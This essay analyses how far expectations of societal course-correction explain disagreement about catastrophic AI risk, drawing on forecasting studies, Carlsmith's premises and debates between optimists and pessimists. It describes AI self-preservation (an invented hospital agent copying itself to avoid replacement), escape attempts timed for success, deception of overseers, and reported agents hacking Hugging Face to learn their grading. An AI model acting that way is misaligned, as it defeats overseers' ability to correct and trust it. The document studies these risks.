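# Will society fix AI dangers in time? How far this question explains disagreement about catastrophic AI risk

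## What counts as course-correction, and what the disagreement is

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think that future systems could do enormous harm, even causing human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, and well-informed people give very different estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar counts 169 participants, made up of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting competitions). The AI experts estimated a much higher risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and months of debate changed neither group's estimates much.

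The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 people with high estimates of the risk (the concerned group) and 11 with low ones (the skeptic group) for an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that after eight weeks each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. Their median estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were still 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the skeptic group.

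One possible explanation for the disagreement is that skeptics expect governments, companies and researchers to notice the danger and deal with it, while the concerned expect them to fail. Rosenberg and colleagues list expectations about society's response among four drivers of the disagreement. The others are how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the study's leaders, gives a general faith or lack of faith in regulation as an example of a deeper difference in worldview. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, remarks that people who are not very worried often seem to assume that somebody will do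 the safety work properly.

They are assuming what is usually called course-correction, which means noticing a danger and changing behaviour, rules or technology enough, and early enough, to avert catastrophe. This assumption combines several beliefs, and a person can hold some of them without the rest.

### The terms

The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would mean about 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a collapse as world output staying below $1 trillion a year, or the population staying below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

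Under these definitions, AI could kill half of humanity without causing an existential catastrophe, provided the survivors rebuilt. So someone may give a low estimate of existential risk partly because they expect humanity to recover from a disaster, which is different from expecting course-correction to prevent one.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and much of the worry about extinction involves misaligned systems too capable for anyone to stop.

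A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger question, or change how far two people disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the size of the change must be weighted by its likelihood. A forecaster might put the risk at 10% and say that some shocking discovery would raise it to 50%, but give that discovery only a 1% chance. On average, learning whether it happens will shift the estimate by less than one percentage point. A question with even odds of moving the estimate to 15% or to 5% shifts it by five points either way, so it is the better crux. The researchers call the shocking discovery a "red flag", and many arguments about what would change someone's mind on AI are about red flags.

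A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. Usage varies widely. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* describes a broad sense, which covers any AI-caused event that raises concern, and a narrow one, which requires something like mass death. If an AI system tried to break out of its safeguards and its operators caught it in time, that would be a warning shot only in the broad sense. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes a definition of a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more worried about the next one. It uses "fire alarm" only for an event that makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable.

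Several of these definitions include people's reaction to the event. If an event counts as a warning shot only when it alarms people, then warning shots alarm people by definition, and no historical evidence could show otherwise. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects to this circularity in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot may be promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. It is clearer to define a warning shot by the event alone, so that one everyone ignores still counts.

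### Four steps, and one invented incident

Course-correction succeeds only if a warning occurs before it is too late, someone notices it and interprets it correctly, and the response is adequate and comes in time.

Suppose a chain of hospitals uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to order its supplies. A week before the hospitals plan to replace it, the agent copies itself to a rented server and pays the rent out of the supplies budget, apparently so that it can keep ordering. A bookkeeper questions the invoice. Nobody is hurt, and the hospitals lose only $340. But an AI system has resisted replacement, and a much more capable one might do so irreversibly.

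The hospitals were lucky to get a warning, because their agent was capable enough to try this but too clumsy to hide the bill. A more capable agent might have disguised the payment or waited until nobody could stop it. Clumsy attempts like this one may continue for years before AI systems become too capable to fail, or there may be hardly any. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, doubt that anyone should count on having those years. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems might show no unambiguously alarming behaviour while they are still too weak to be dangerous.

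Next, somebody has to understand what the invoice means. The bookkeeper might simply pay it. If she asks questions, the IT department might find a faulty permission setting, fix it and close the ticket. Gwern's point that one person's warning shot is another's minor bug applies here, because nothing terrible happened. The managers could even feel reassured, since the bookkeeper caught the problem. Some dangers also won't produce anything as visible as an invoice. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), expects that humans would lose control of an AI system gradually at first, without the obvious alarms seen in films.

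Reading an incident correctly includes identifying its cause. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable source, wiring with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, and rebuilt the spacecraft accordingly. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies typically retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. If that is right, the hospitals' supplier could take the incident seriously and still learn little from it.

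Suppose, though, that everyone interprets the event correctly. The supplier withdraws the agent the same afternoon. A regulator's inquiry takes eight months, the legislature then takes two years to pass a law, and the law takes effect a year later. The response lag is the time between the first usable warning and a measure that reduces the danger. Here it is a few hours for the withdrawal and more than three and a half years for the law.

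Whether three and a half years is "in time" depends on how soon another system could do on a large scale what this one did with $340. The law is early if that is ten years away and late if it is two, even though nobody delayed. Two people can therefore agree about how slow legislatures are and still disagree about whether society will act in time, because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. In the 2023 study, the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 405 years later than the concerned group's. Some apparent confidence in institutions may therefore be a belief that they have plenty of time.

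Finally, the law has to work. A law requiring hospitals to have a human approve every payment an AI agent makes would have stopped this agent, but it wouldn't stop one that writes software inside an AI company and makes no payments. A better law might still fail because there are too few inspectors to enforce it. Or developers might respond by penalising agents in training for any mention of copying, and so produce agents that copy themselves without mentioning it, which would be worse than no response.

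Experts can agree that society will respond to AI dangers and still disagree about whether the response will be adequate. During the 2023 study, one skeptic recalled a debate between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. In the skeptic's account, LeCun thought safeguards built into existing systems would be adequate, while Russell thought the field needed to build different systems altogether. A prompt and sincere effort to add safeguards would therefore succeed by LeCun's standard but fail to address the problem as Russell saw it.

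Failure at any of these points need not be final. If the hospitals learn nothing in March, another agent may do something similar in June, and the sequence starts again. Someone who expects a long run of small, survivable failures can have a low opinion of each response and still expect society to correct course eventually, but someone who expects very few chances can't reasonably hold both views.

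### Who does the correcting

"Society" is too broad a term for the people who would have to act. Among them, developers can move fastest. The hospitals' supplier can switch off an agent in an afternoon, and its engineers can change how they train the next one. But they cannot make their competitors do the same, and a careful company may simply lose business to a careless one.

Governments can bind every company within their borders. They can require tests before release, license the largest systems or forbid some uses outright, but they usually need evidence, drafting time and a majority. Markets and courts can put pressure on companies without a new law, because customers can leave, insurers can raise premiums, and injured people can sue. This pressure works well for harms that are common, visible and traceable to somebody with money. It works poorly for extinction, since no one would be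 left to collect damages, and for sums as small as the hospitals' $340, which would give an insurer little reason to act.

International agreement matters when a danger created in one country threatens the rest, because even a perfect national law on AI agents leaves the same agents legal in other countries. A rough model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

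A forecast that "society will respond" may therefore be about engineers, legislators, judges or diplomats, and which of them has to succeed depends on the danger. The record of international treaties hardly matters if a few careful companies can keep every dangerous system under control. But if a single reckless developer anywhere could cause the catastrophe, good conduct by the others is not enough.

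### Correction after a warning and precaution before one

Before giving the agent access to money, the hospitals could have tested how it behaved when told it would be replaced, or blocked it from renting servers. Either step might have prevented the incident. Such steps are precaution, which relies on argument and foresight, whereas correction happens only after something goes wrong.

Forecasters often mix the two. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the arguments about society's response under one heading, and the skeptics quoted there rely on both. One, under the alias Kim, thought it plausible that developers would train powerful systems with "many safeguards and monitoring" from the start. Another, James, compared humanity to an immune system and expected that "something bad is going to trigger humans to do something about it", an argument that, unlike Kim's, depends on a warning shot.

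The difference matters most to people who doubt that useful warnings will come. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act on the evidence already available, partly because a clear warning may never come and partly because warnings are most useful to those who have prepared for them. If they also expected governments to take precautions without a warning, their pessimism about warnings would not by itself be a reason to think catastrophe likely.

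In practice, the same measure can be both a correction and a precaution. A rule adopted after the hospital incident corrects a problem with supply-ordering agents and is also a precaution against anything larger. Measures against extinction are useful only if they come beforehand, so the only question is whether a smaller event prompts them.

### Rules that pass, rules that work, rules that come in time

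People who say that governments will deal with AI may be predicting that governments will pass rules, that the rules will reduce the danger, or that this will happen soon enough. The hospital law could pass promptly and be useless, or be excellent but come into force too late. A new law shows that governments act, but not whether the law will reduce the danger or do so in time.

In the 2023 study, some forecasters changed their view on one of these predictions without settling the others. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates of existential catastrophe during the project, and three of them gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public attention had made coordination and a slowdown in research seem more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. Neither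 predicted a particular rule, let alone an effective one. The third thought it somewhat likely that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt regulation that "meaningfully reduces risk", and went from 21% to 18%. So a person can expect governments to act and do some good, and still think the chance of existential catastrophe is nearly one in five.

A skeptic can also think the risk is low without being confident that society will fix the problem in time, as a recorded call shows. A concerned participant with the alias Wesley asked a skeptic, Blake, whether existing safeguards basically worked or whether people would invent better ones in time. Blake, who put the risk at about one in a thousand, said that current safeguards did not look sufficient and did not know whether better ones would arrive in time. When pressed, Blake guessed that the effort would be "haphazard and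 partially effective". Wesley could not see how anyone got from that answer to one in a thousand. The moderator wondered whether Blake was leaving room for the many possibilities that nobody had yet thought of, and Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well for humans. This was only one call, so it is thin evidence about skeptics in general.

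## Arguments for and against expecting society to respond in time

In August 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked Rohin Shah how likely it was that AI safety would work out by default. Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, gave a very rough estimate of 90%. This was the chance that AI systems pursuing their own goals would not cause human extinction, even if the people already working to protect the long-term future did nothing more. His main reason, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, was that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before any failure could kill everyone, and researchers would learn from the small failures.

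AI Impacts also interviewed four other relatively optimistic researchers. Bergal reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020) that all five seemed to expect progress without a sudden jump. Adam Gleave thought that hundreds of times more people would naturally work on safety nearer the time. Paul Christiano described a common attitude in machine learning, that researchers will try many things, run into some problems, and "probably solve them". He thought the most important disagreement between optimists and pessimists was probably whether this attitude is right.

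Bergal noticed that little of this reasoning was technical. Economists or sociologists might be better than AI safety researchers at predicting whether researchers will stop and repair a faulty system or work around the fault and release it again. Shah and Christiano both said that seeing how institutions handled similar problems could change their minds.

Shah's 90% leaves a 10% chance of extinction, which is half the concerned group's 20% but about eighty times the skeptic group's 0.12%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shah counted only one route to extinction, assumed no extra effort and had not yet adjusted for other researchers' opinions. Even so, someone can be fairly confident that society will correct AI dangers in time and still be far more worried than the median skeptic.

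Shah's confidence that society would respond in time also depended on how fast AI improved. If AI went from below human level to ten thousand times above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more, though he trusted this estimate even less than his others.

### Would a dangerous AI fail first?

Probability gives one reason to expect small failures first. Suppose AI systems repeatedly try to escape human control, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. The chance of at least one failure before the first success is the chance that the first attempt fails, 1 − *p*. If *p* is 1%, that is 99%. The chance of at least ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, or about 90%, and on average there would be (1 − *p*)/*p* = 99 failures to learn from.

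A failure is only useful if it leads somebody to fix the problem. Call the chance of that *c*, which combines noticing the attempt, understanding it and responding well. Each attempt then ends in escape, with probability *p*, or in correction, with probability (1 − *p*)*c*, or in neither, and then another attempt follows. The chance that correction comes before escape is

(1 − *p*)*c* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

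If *p* is 1% and *c* is 10%, the chance of correction is about 91%. But if people notice one failure in ten and properly fix one in ten of the failures they notice, *c* is 1% and the chance falls to about 50%.

The formula also leaves out time. Suppose a more capable model appears every six months and tries once to escape. The first model has a 1% chance of success, and the chance doubles with each new model. There is still a 99% chance that an attempt fails before one succeeds. But the seventh model arrives three years after the first, and by then there is an 82% chance that at least one has escaped. The law in the hospital example took more than three and a half years. If the models came a year apart, only four would make their attempts before that law took effect, and the chance that at least one escaped would be 14%.

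All this assumes that AI systems make attempts when the odds are poor. A system that understood its position might wait until it had a 90% chance of success. People would then have only a 10% chance of seeing a failed attempt before a successful one, no matter how many weaker systems had come before, because those would have waited too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that leave people a last chance to shut it down. Any warning would almost have to come from a much weaker system.

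Shah answered that weaker systems would also try to deceive people, and would do it badly. He thought that an extinction caused by AI would almost certainly involve deception, and that it would be very surprising if nobody had caught an AI deceiving people before then. When the interviewers suggested that people might mistake deception for an ordinary malfunction, Shah admitted he had no particular argument against this. Early failures could also come from bad judgement, since a system that believes it has a 90% chance of escaping but really has 5% will usually fail. A system that expects its developers to replace it tomorrow might reasonably try to escape even with a 5% chance.

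Developers can train such failures away, though, and may be left with only the systems that wait until they are likely to succeed. Running a thousand copies of one model also doesn't give a thousand independent chances of an early blunder, because copies tend to judge a situation alike. So the argument from failed attempts is fairly strong for the earliest systems capable of trying, but gets weaker afterwards unless people find out why those systems tried.

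Events in 2026 partly supported Shah's view. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who think of AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, stress that such behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and still bad at hiding their traces. The incident makes it hard to maintain that no warning will come at all. But it is weak evidence about the systems that matter most, because clumsy agents would get caught whether or not more capable ones later learn to wait.

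A catastrophe might also involve no attempt at escape, and therefore no failed attempts. Shah himself raised the possibility that people could hand one task after another to AI systems that do them better, until the systems run the whole economy and humans have little say in it, without any deception. Christiano had described a similar process earlier in 2019. His essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes AI systems getting better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, while people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they actually want. In that case, correction would fail at the first step, because there would never be a distinct event to react to.

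### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about the next step, in which people notice a warning and understand it. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm would have made it acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argued that AI would produce many warning signs, but none that would make it acceptable to react in the way a fire alarm does.

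Familiarity may dull people's response further. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 people sometimes said the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. By August 2025 researchers had seen AI systems do both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares judged the response to be "a collective shrug". People always had an excuse, in their account, because the behaviour was rare, the scenario was contrived, or the model was perhaps only playing a role. They expect the next attempt to be a little more competent and no longer news. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

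A year later, people were less indifferent. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the reaction to the 2026 incidents as "fierce", even though the harm was small, and credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure. According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, safety fears have dominated the public debate about AI at least once a year since 2023. This repeated alarm could mean that concern is building up, or that it keeps fading.

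People who paid attention to the Hugging Face incident also disagreed about what had happened. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, most AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while most security specialists saw companies neglecting basic precautions. These explanations call for different fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan would put additional money into control, meaning methods that limit what an agent can do regardless of its goals, and they think known methods would have prevented the incident. If the safety researchers are right about covert reasoning, better control methods will help only for a while.

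One remedy is to agree beforehand on what counts as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) offers policymakers a five-level scale. At Level 0, nobody has seen any sign of losing control of an AI system, and at Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in actual use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. Such a scale could partly serve as a fire alarm if governments adopt it before they need it.

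### Repairs, races and wrong lessons

Shah expected that once people understood a warning, researchers would deal with the underlying problem and not "just hack around it". Shah gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research after someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was correct because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is encouraging, but fairness is an easy case because society can live with an unfair system while researchers improve it, and it may not have that chance with a system that is waiting for an opportunity to escape.

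Bergal's impression was that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, expected incentives to favour hacking around problems. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* wrote that ordinary programmers don't stop to correct broken systems either, and quoted the old Facebook motto "move fast and break things". In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan used the same phrase to describe AI companies' attitude, and admitted that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". Their admission carries some weight because they are among the best-known defenders of the optimistic view.

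Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a conscientious AI company would struggle. The US Federal Aviation Administration examines every plane crash so thoroughly that it keeps fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. They argue that no AI company can investigate its failures this thoroughly, because nobody understands the inside of a model well enough to say what went wrong. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases in which users suffered psychosis or killed themselves.

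Competition is another reason to expect society to fix AI dangers poorly. Shah doubted that it would make anyone race ahead with no thought for safety, because extinction would be as bad for the winner as for everyone else, and he saw no point at which one side could declare victory. He would be "a bit worried", though, if the United States and China each believed that whoever finished first would win everything. His argument about extinction also doesn't give developers a reason to slow down if they think the risk is negligible.

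In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan point to industries in which firms once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. Firms could do so because other people bore the consequences, and this competition ended once regulation made the firms bear them. Self-driving cars are a recent example. Waymo was cautious and now leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media turned out worse, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product and regulators were slow to act. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to produce cases of both kinds.

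Regulators in those industries could work out the rules over many years and many fatal accidents. These precedents are a reason to expect society to prevent extinction only if smaller AI accidents lead to rules that would also prevent the largest ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a disaster involving AI would lead society to fix the danger. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon and kills a large part of the population. AI companies might reply that the real danger was always bad people, and that the companies must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, they might say the model was too stupid to see through the trick and the solution is a smarter one. People could sincerely believe either argument and speed up the development of superintelligence as a result.

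A disaster would lead to restraint only if several conditions were met. People must be able to tell that AI was responsible, which would be difficult in a pandemic, given that scientists still argue about where COVID-19 came from. The disaster must come as a shock, because people would get used to cyberattacks that got slightly worse every month. The public must turn against the development of more capable AI, even when the most obvious defence against an AI attack is more AI. And somebody in office must have a workable policy ready. Yudkowsky and Soares give the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent for this last condition. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and they used the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an excuse, although Iraq had little to do with them. In the same way, a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians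 already wanted the ban.

### How much time slow adoption buys

Kapoor and Narayanan have a separate reason to expect a response in time. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products, and they expect the whole process to take decades. Factories needed nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Hospitals, for example, have good reason to be careful after a widely sold program for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases.

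On this view, an AI system must work well on minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. The obvious objection is that a deceptive system would behave well on minor tasks until it was given important ones. Kapoor and Narayanan call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect advances in AI to help developers detect it.

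*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but still expects AI to change human life more than any earlier technology. A more serious objection is that slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives no protection from a model that does damage while its developers are still testing it. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan thought that risks came mainly from the use of AI in the wider world, so the pace of research hardly mattered. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and in 2026 the two conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks from development and testing.

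Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the evaluation group METR, told Wiblin in October 2025 that AI might soon automate AI research and make progress far faster. Cotra wanted better early warning systems, transparency requirements for AI companies, and a plan to speed up society's response too, by putting AI labour to work on the problems that AI creates.

Kapoor and Narayanan also put much of their hope in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and power companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. Such measures help even if nobody foresees the particular attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, makes a similar case, arguing that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. Resilience is less useful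 against extinction, from which nobody recovers, unless it stops a smaller disaster from leading to extinction.

Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology* sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor are harsher in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which calls governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". The US government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They still remain fairly calm, partly because they consider catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might turn out to be zero. That belief is about AI and has little to do with how well society responds.

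Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, holds a milder version of this view. In a more recent interview with Wiblin, he said that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophic goals by default. If dangerous goals arise less often, society has fewer problems to correct.

### The warning paradox

Forecasts of AI risk are partly self-defeating. People who warn of a catastrophe usually hope to prevent it, and if enough others believe them and act, the risk falls and the warning looks exaggerated. The risk stays high if nobody believes them.

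Suppose that the risk would be 40% if nobody worried, and that people's efforts reduce it by one percentage point for every two points of risk they believe in. If everyone believes a forecast of 40%, the risk falls to 20% and the forecast was too high. If everyone believes a forecast of 20%, people do less, so the risk falls only to 30% and the forecast was too low. Only a forecast of about 27% would match the risk that remains after everyone believes it.

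One person's estimate rarely changes what a government does, and worry doesn't always help. A frightened government might decide to build the dangerous system before its rivals do. Confidence can also undermine itself if people relax because they expect others to act. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine readers who conclude that things may turn out fine without their help now that people know about the danger. Despair might also keep people from acting. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and "self-fulfilling" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). But he also finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

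A risk estimate is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says what response from society it assumes. Shah did so, but most estimates don't state this assumption. One person may say 50%, meaning the risk if everyone carries on as now, and another may say 5%, having already allowed for the alarm and new laws they expect. These two could agree about how dangerous AI is and which measures would work, and differ only on whether anyone will take them.

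## How much of a gap in risk estimates this belief could explain

Call the risk of catastrophe if nobody corrects course *D*, and the chance that correction works *c*. A person's estimate of the risk is then

*D* × (1 − *c*).

Someone who puts *D* at 20% and *c* at 75% will estimate the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Here *c* is the chance that correction works in the cases where AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Those are probably the hard cases, with fast or deceptive AI, so general confidence in governments and companies may be a poor guide to *c*.

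The formula gives a rough test of how much a belief in course-correction could explain, although this calculation doesn't appear in the forecasting studies. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If the experts put *c* at 50%, their *D* was 6%. Superforecasters who agreed with them about *D* would need to put *c* at about 94% to arrive at 0.38%.

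The median risk estimates in the 2023 study were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. If the concerned group saw an even chance of correction, *D* would be 40%, and the skeptics would need a *c* of 99.7% to reach their estimate from the same *D*. Even if the concerned group saw no chance of correction, *D* would be 20%, and the skeptics would still need a *c* of 99.4%.

Justifying 99.7% confidence that society will avert a danger takes far more evidence than justifying 94%. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb, puts the chance of another success after *n* successes and no failures at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that rule, someone with no other information would reach 94% after society had averted about 14 comparable dangers in a row. Reaching 99.7% would take about 330, and society hasn't faced that many, let alone averted them all.

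A skeptic might reach 99.7% by trusting several lines of defence. If developers stopped 95% of dangerous systems and governments stopped 95% of the rest, only one in 400 would get through. But a system that fooled its developers would probably fool regulators too, and one that improved too fast for engineers to respond would certainly improve too fast for a legislature to respond.

So a difference in *c* could plausibly produce the whole gap in the tournament, but is unlikely to produce the whole gap in the 2023 study. If the concerned group set *c* at 50% and the skeptics at 95%, that alone would make their estimates differ by a factor of 10. To produce the rest of the 2023 gap, they would also have to disagree about *D* by a factor of about 17.

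### Carlsmith's six premises

Better evidence would come from people who break their estimates into parts. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that can plan and understand what power would do for them (65%).
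2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
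6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but the figures above are the original ones. The original central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood, and low and high guesses for the premises gave results from 1% to 40%.

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean people noticing that an AI system is seeking power and stopping it. This might be easy if a laboratory catches a system opening a Bitcoin wallet, and very hard if the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He expects a good number of warning shots, and thinks that frightening failures could lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans. But he thinks it is overoptimistic to rely on such responses. Climate change was still getting worse when he wrote, even though scientists first calculated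 the greenhouse effect in 1896.

Carlsmith's six premises do not include a separate one for society failing to correct course. The premise about a trillion dollars of damage covers part of that failure, because he expects warnings well before then, and the damage occurs only if people did not respond to them adequately. The disempowerment premise covers what happens next, and his 40% estimate for it allows for the possibility that the world stops the problem even at that late stage.

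### Where the superforecasters differed

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one of them first worked alone in September 2022. They then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the comparison in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

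The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, while Carlsmith's multiply to 21%. If they had agreed with him about the other three, their overall estimate would have been 10%, twice his. Nate Soares also reviewed the report, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and his off-the-cuff figures for the six premises multiply to 69%.

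Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they can divide such a gap among the premises. Each premise's share is

ln(ratio for that premise) / ln(ratio of the totals).

For disempowerment, Carlsmith's 40% is 8 times the superforecasters' 5%. His total is about 25 times theirs, if theirs is the product of their six medians. Disempowerment's share of the gap, on a log scale, is therefore ln 8 / ln 25, or 65%. A negative share means disagreement on a premise narrows the gap. Neither Carlsmith nor Good Judgment split the gap this way, but the split follows from their figures.

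| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares | Share of gap, Carlsmith and superforecasters | Share of gap, Soares and Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 85% | −6% | 10% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% | −4% | 9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 90% | −12% | 31% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 30% | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 65% | 33% |
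| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% | 27% | 2% |
| Product or total | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% | 100% | 100% |

The two premises that involve correction most directly, trillion-dollar damage and disempowerment, account for 95% of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. If the superforecasters had adopted his figures for those two and kept their own for the other four, the product of their six estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 4.3%. The same two premises account for only 48% of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, who also disagreed greatly about how hard alignment is.

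The last premise accounts for 27% of the gap with the superforecasters, but it does not concern correction. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Someone who expects AI systems to make good use of the world might not count the loss of human power as such a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of philosophy or ethics.

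### What the split mixes together

The 95% figure probably overstates how much beliefs about correction matter. An AI system might do a trillion dollars of damage but no more because people stop it, or because it was never capable of worse.

Soares had both reasons in mind. He thought few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expected society to waste any warning it got. He saw COVID-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he predicted that governments would not even ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

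Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had provoked a strong reaction. He imagined a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before others stopped it by turning off the entire internet. He could readily imagine this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but thought it very unlikely that an AI could kill 50 million people but no more. In this scenario, they disagreed less about how society would react than about what AI could do, but both questions affect their estimates of the risk of disempowerment.

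If half of the disagreement about disempowerment between Carlsmith and the superforecasters was about AI's capabilities, correction would account for about 62% of the gap between their risk estimates. If all of it was about capabilities, the share would be 30%. Even the 30% figure treats the trillion-dollar premise as purely about correction, although Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that premise include the possibility that the systems will be too limited to do so much damage.

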